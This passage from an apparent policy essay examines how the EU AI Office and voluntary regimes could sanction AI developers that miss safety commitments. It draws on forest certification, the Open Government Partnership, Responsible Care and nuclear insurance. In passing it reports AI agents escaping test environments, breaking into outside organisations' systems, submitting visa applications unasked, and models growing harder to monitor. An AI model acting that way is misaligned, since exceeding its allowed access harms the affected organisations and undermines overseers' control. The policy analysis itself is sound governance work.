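The Commission took a harder tone on the day the researchers published. Cornelißen quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models.

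In October the Commission moved from informal contact to formal questions. On the 9th, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had reached outside systems. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting that day about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, according to the European Commission. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The Commission therefore escalated roughly as the theory of responsive regulation recommends, although it had no published schedule for doing so.

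By late November, the questions also covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about changed practices covers much of what a remediation plan contains, but it does not commit the companies to future steps or dates.

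In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information. Neither company had received a fine under the Act.

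The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that leave a testing environment. Some lawyers think the Act does not, because the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

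The Commission's reading is better policy, because an organisation that an AI agent reaches suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was being tested. But the exemption is part of the law, and legislators had good reasons to let companies experiment without a regulator's approval. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still act on the released versions of the same models by asking whether the providers had assessed the risk of losing control of them. The missing biological test in the example would not raise this problem, because the provider had already released the model.

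### Staff and speed

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers took effect, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency was helping.

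Christoph considers the AI Office badly short of resources. He cites a report by Pour Demain, an organisation that campaigns for stricter enforcement. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit. The comparison is rough because other units also deal with these models. But the AI Office has since taken on the supervision of many AI systems as well, though it can recover the cost of some of that work from the companies.

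The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts. They should help most with evaluations, where the office may need a virologist for only a few weeks. They cannot replace permanent staff who read incident reports, follow up on late answers and notice when a provider has changed its testing without saying so. Forty specialists are also far more than any American state appears to have.

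Critics also doubt that the Commission will use its powers or can check what providers report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the full range of measures, including evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and called for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* quotes a compliance manager who doubted, before enforcement started, that the Act would change much.

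Regnier responded to such doubts by saying that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". The Commission sent its first requests within weeks, and it has since pressed the two companies whose agents caused the most concern. The critics are right that the Commission cannot verify anything just by asking questions. If the AI Office evaluated one widely used model and published a summary, the results would show whether it can detect a weak or missing test.

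Experience with the Digital Services Act suggests that fines may take much longer. Its duties for very large platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine 28 months later, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine for a model provider would come around the end of 2028. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic could move faster, since both incidents are well documented. But an overdue safety test needs a response within weeks, so the Commission will have to respond to one by requesting measures and issuing interim orders.

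## How voluntary regimes can respond without a regulator

Voluntary regimes have no equivalent of the European Commission's power to fine a provider that ignores it. Signatories that missed the Seoul deadline got nothing worse than poor grades. The organisers of a voluntary regime can still penalise a missed commitment, but only if members get something from the regime that they would not want to lose.

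### What can replace a fine

| Sanction | What the organisers do | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Published status | List each promise as met, late or missed | Promises with dates, and somebody trusted to judge them |
| Required explanation | Make the member state publicly why it is late and when it will finish | Somebody who checks the new date |
| Outside review | Send in a reviewer the member did not choose | Access to records, and money to pay the reviewer |
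| Suspension | Take away the member's label, vote or seat until it corrects the failure | A written condition for return |
| Expulsion | End the membership | Other members who are willing to lose a big name |
| Loss of a benefit | Persuade buyers, governments or insurers to treat the member as an outsider | A benefit that outsiders cannot easily get |

A late system card might need only a public status notice and an explanation, while a skipped biological test would justify an outside review at once. But even the mildest sanction requires someone to judge whether a member of the regime kept its promise. Other members are poorly placed to do this because they compete with it. They may go easy on it so that it will go easy on them. If they jointly shut a rival out of a market, they may break competition law, so a buyer or a government should decide whether to withhold benefits.

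### Forest certification

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a nonprofit, sets standards for managing forests. Forest owners who meet them can sell their wood under its label. Independent certifiers inspect the forests, normally every year, and classify each failure as minor or major. A minor failure is unusual or temporary and has limited effects. A major one defeats the purpose of the requirement, for example because it is repeated or systematic.

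FSC's long-standing rules for certifiers work as follows:

1. The company has up to a year to correct a minor failure and three months to correct a major one. In exceptional cases, the certifier can double these periods.
2. A minor failure that the company does not correct in time becomes a major one, with three more months.
3. If the company does not correct a major failure in time, the certifier suspends its certificate, and it can no longer sell its wood as certified.
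4. Five or more major failures in one annual inspection lead to suspension within days.
5. A company that stays suspended for too long, normally a year, loses its certificate.

Suppose a certifier finds on 1 March 2027 that a company has a gap in its training records and has logged illegally beside a stream. The company must deal with the logging by 1 June 2027 and the records by 1 March 2028. If it ignores the records, it faces suspension on 1 June 2028. Even a trivial failure can therefore lead to suspension after 15 months, and this doesn't depend on an official being willing to escalate.

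More serious failures get less time, although they are often harder to repair. FSC makes this workable by accepting action within the three months that prevents new cases, even if the full repair takes longer. Filters on an untested AI model would serve the same purpose while the developer finished the test.

The certifier can enforce these rules because it controls a label that the company wants. But the company also chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to call failures minor. A separate accreditation body audits the certifiers to limit this problem.

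Forest certification's rules are more encouraging than the evidence on its results. *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage, 2017) examined the corrections that certifiers had demanded in Mexico and found that most were minor and procedural. *Does Eco-Certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no sign that certification there had reduced deforestation. Managers of well-run forests may have been the most likely to seek certification, which would have left little to improve. Still, a regime can process corrections on time without changing much that matters.

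FSC can also cut ties with a whole company. It did so in 2007 with Asia Pulp & Paper, which critics accused of destroying rainforest in Indonesia. FSC didn't introduce a general framework for how such companies could return until 2023. The framework requires them to remedy past social and environmental harm. An AI regime should write its conditions for return before it expels anyone, because a company that can't return has less reason to improve.

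### The Open Government Partnership

Eight governments founded the Open Government Partnership (OGP) in 2011. Members promise to publish action plans for making government more transparent, usually every two years, and to let independent reviewers assess them. OGP cannot fine a country, so it changes the country's status.

Under the Open Government Partnership's early rules, a government that published its plan more than four months late received a letter saying it had acted contrary to the process. A second consecutive failure put it under review, which brought offers of help as well as scrutiny. If the review did not work, the steering committee could declare the country inactive. An inactive country cannot vote in the partnership's elections and can attend events only as an observer. It becomes active again by meeting the requirement it missed.

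The Open Government Partnership (OGP) declared Turkey inactive in September 2016 for failing to produce a new plan, and Turkey later dropped out. Azerbaijan had become inactive in May 2016 under a separate procedure for complaints about a member's conduct. Civil society groups had complained in March 2015 about its restrictions on independent organisations, so the decision took 14 months. Azerbaijan later eased a few rules, but OGP found this insufficient and suspended it in 2018. Hungary faced a similar complaint in July 2015 and left the partnership in December 2016.

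The procedure kept OGP from vouching for governments that ignored its rules, but it did not make those three governments comply, because losing a vote in OGP did them very little harm. Embarrassment probably works better on governments that want to look open, and those governments are less likely to reach the last step. Waiting for two missed cycles would also be far too slow for AI developers.

### Responsible Care

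The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But in the early years members reported their own progress, the association didn't require outside checks, and it was not known to have expelled any member for breaking the codes.

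King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They compared members' toxic releases with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data that American factories must report to the government. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined to improve their image. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

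The study does not prove that joining made companies worse, since companies that chose to join may have differed from others in ways the data did not capture. Later research is mixed. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. Their companion study estimated that taking part reduced accidents by more than two thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, AI developers may keep voluntary promises to protect their model weights, which are worth billions to them, more readily than promises to test for harm to other people.

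In the early 2000s, the association began publishing results for individual companies and requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The studies above cover earlier years, so they cannot show whether these changes helped.

### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight the accord calls for: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the others' reports. The accord had no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table shows those dates, which come from Stan.

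| Date | Commitment | Could outsiders tell if a company missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Hardly, since a company could rename an existing team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company has to name the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
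| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | No, because a company that aimed and failed has kept its word |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord carries no clear penalty for missing any of these dates and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report in 2027 and still have met every date. The accord also requires the internal team to ensure "that any issues are remediated", but the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives no time limit.

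The administration has nevertheless made threats. In October the task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). Its leaders added that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). They did not say how late a notification could be or what would happen to a company that did not comply. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting that week.

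Basu reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The government can apply more than moral pressure, as it did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. But a company cannot tell whether naming an auditor late would lead to a phone call or a much harsher response. It would be better to publish a modest response now. The following is a suggested schedule for a company that has not named an auditor by 31 December.

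| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The task force publishes which companies have met each December commitment |
| 11 January | The company publishes its reason and a new date, no later than 31 January |
| 1 February | If it still has no auditor, the task force picks one and the company pays |
| 1 March | If the company refuses, the task force suspends it from the accord, and federal agencies sign no new contracts for its models until it accepts an auditor |

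The company would have to agree to these terms in advance, since the accord gives the task force no power to choose the company's auditor. The ban should cover only new contracts, because agencies may depend on a model they already use and would press for exceptions to a wider ban. Some agencies would also need a legal basis for the ban.

The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from 15 October, to settle how the government should handle AI. That is twelve days after the January deadline, so if the task force published a list of missed dates then, the companies' record could inform its recommendations. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and legislators considering this would want to know whether the voluntary version had worked.

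Someone outside the companies should keep that list. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum could collect documents efficiently, but it is an industry association, and keeping the list would require it to embarrass the companies it serves.

### The Paris Call

The commitments in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, are harder to miss because they have no deadlines. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to building ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

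The Paris Call does not specify what follows a breach. Its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This could matter in the EU, where the AI Office already has powers, but it adds little in countries without such standards. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

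Even the membership is unclear. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. The counts may differ because some signatures arrived later, but a regime cannot suspend a member if nobody keeps an official list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Signatories to the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If each developer had to file an entry within 30 days of releasing a model, a missing entry would show a missed commitment without an investigation. The Paris Call currently has no sanctions. France, which hosted the meeting, could introduce a weak one by proposing this deadline and publishing a list of late entries every quarter.

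### Procedures inside the companies

A company's own staff will usually learn of a breach first. An internal procedure needs a way to report it, an investigator who does not answer to the managers responsible for the release, and a deadline for telling the board. It also needs a rule on public disclosure if it is to be useful to outsiders.

Anthropic has the anonymous channel and the quarterly board updates described earlier. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also lets employees raise concerns about possible violations, and promises to investigate and take proportionate corrective action if a report is confirmed. Neither company's procedure provides a cure period, because neither sets a deadline for correcting a confirmed breach.

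California's SB 53 makes part of this compulsory. Large developers must give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the statute. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates and normally share reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Breaking a published framework violates SB 53, so staff can use this channel to report a skipped test. But the law does not require the company to tell the public what it found, and quarterly reporting is slow if the model is already on sale.

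A channel also does not help if managers ignore the warnings they receive through it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. A procedure could reduce this risk by requiring a named executive to answer each serious warning in writing before the next release, and by sending the warning and the answer to the board together. This would fit well in the accord's fourth layer, where the board committee must ensure that the company corrects any issues. The procedure would work better if the external auditor could also see warnings that executives had rejected.

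Anthropic's 2024 review remains the clearest case of a developer disclosing breaches of its own framework. It listed tests that were late, weak or replaced with others. Companies have since disclosed much more dramatic events, such as models breaking into outside systems during tests, but incident reports describe what a model did and need not cover whether the company had followed its framework beforehand. A voluntary regime could require members to include this in every incident report, and to publish any confirmed breach within, say, 30 days.

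A company that misses a commitment should disclose the breach separately from any change to the rule. Anthropic was open about both its three-day delay and the longer interval it then adopted, but a less candid company could present every failure as a reason for an easier rule.

### Whether companies would leave or promise less

The main objection to sanctions is that nobody has to belong to a voluntary regime. Hungary left the Open Government Partnership while under scrutiny. A developer could do the same, or stay and replace a promise that has a deadline with a statement of intent. Either way, the public might have less information than under a weak pledge that everyone signed.

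This is a real danger, but going without sanctions has not preserved ambitious promises either. Four leading developers weakened or dropped their commitments to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, although nobody was threatening to enforce them. Keeping every member in a pledge by ignoring failures can also mislead people who take membership as a sign of safety. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade association programmes and found that those without a credible threat of expulsion tended to attract the more polluting companies.

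Organisers can also give developers a financial reason to stay. To use invented figures, suppose membership costs a developer $10 million a year in audits and delayed releases, but qualifies it for government contracts that bring in $15 million of profit as long as it remains in good standing. The developer gains $5 million by staying, even if it has no interest in safety. If the contracts brought in only $8 million, it would leave unless it feared for its reputation.

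Buyers can support a voluntary regime, as they did with forest certification. In 1999 Home Depot, the American home improvement chain, promised to give preference to certified wood, which gave producers a commercial reason to want the label. Hospitals and banks could similarly refuse to buy models from a developer suspended from a safety pledge. They would need a good alternative supplier, however, and only a few developers make the most capable models.

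Insurers helped enforce voluntary safety standards in American nuclear power. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants. INPO grades each plant and shares the results privately among chief executives, which puts pressure on those whose plants score poorly. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, so an operator that left would lose its insurance as well as its standing. The insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

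But even INPO needed help from the regulator. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism seems to have worked only after the government had acted.

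A law can make leaving a voluntary regime pointless. A company that abandons the EU's Code of Practice must still obey the AI Act and show some other way that it does, probably while answering more questions. The White House accord has no such law behind it, so a company that left would escape the audit altogether. Congress could change this without making the accord compulsory. It could require every large developer to undergo an outside audit and let members in good standing use the accord's audit to meet that requirement.

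None of this would stop companies from promising less while remaining members. FSC members cannot write their own standards, which limits the problem, but each company in the accord can apparently choose its own minimum for internal controls. The six have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could set a common minimum before 31 January that members could exceed. They could also require six months' notice before a member leaves or weakens a promise. A developer with an awkward test result in March could then not escape its existing commitments by resigning in April.
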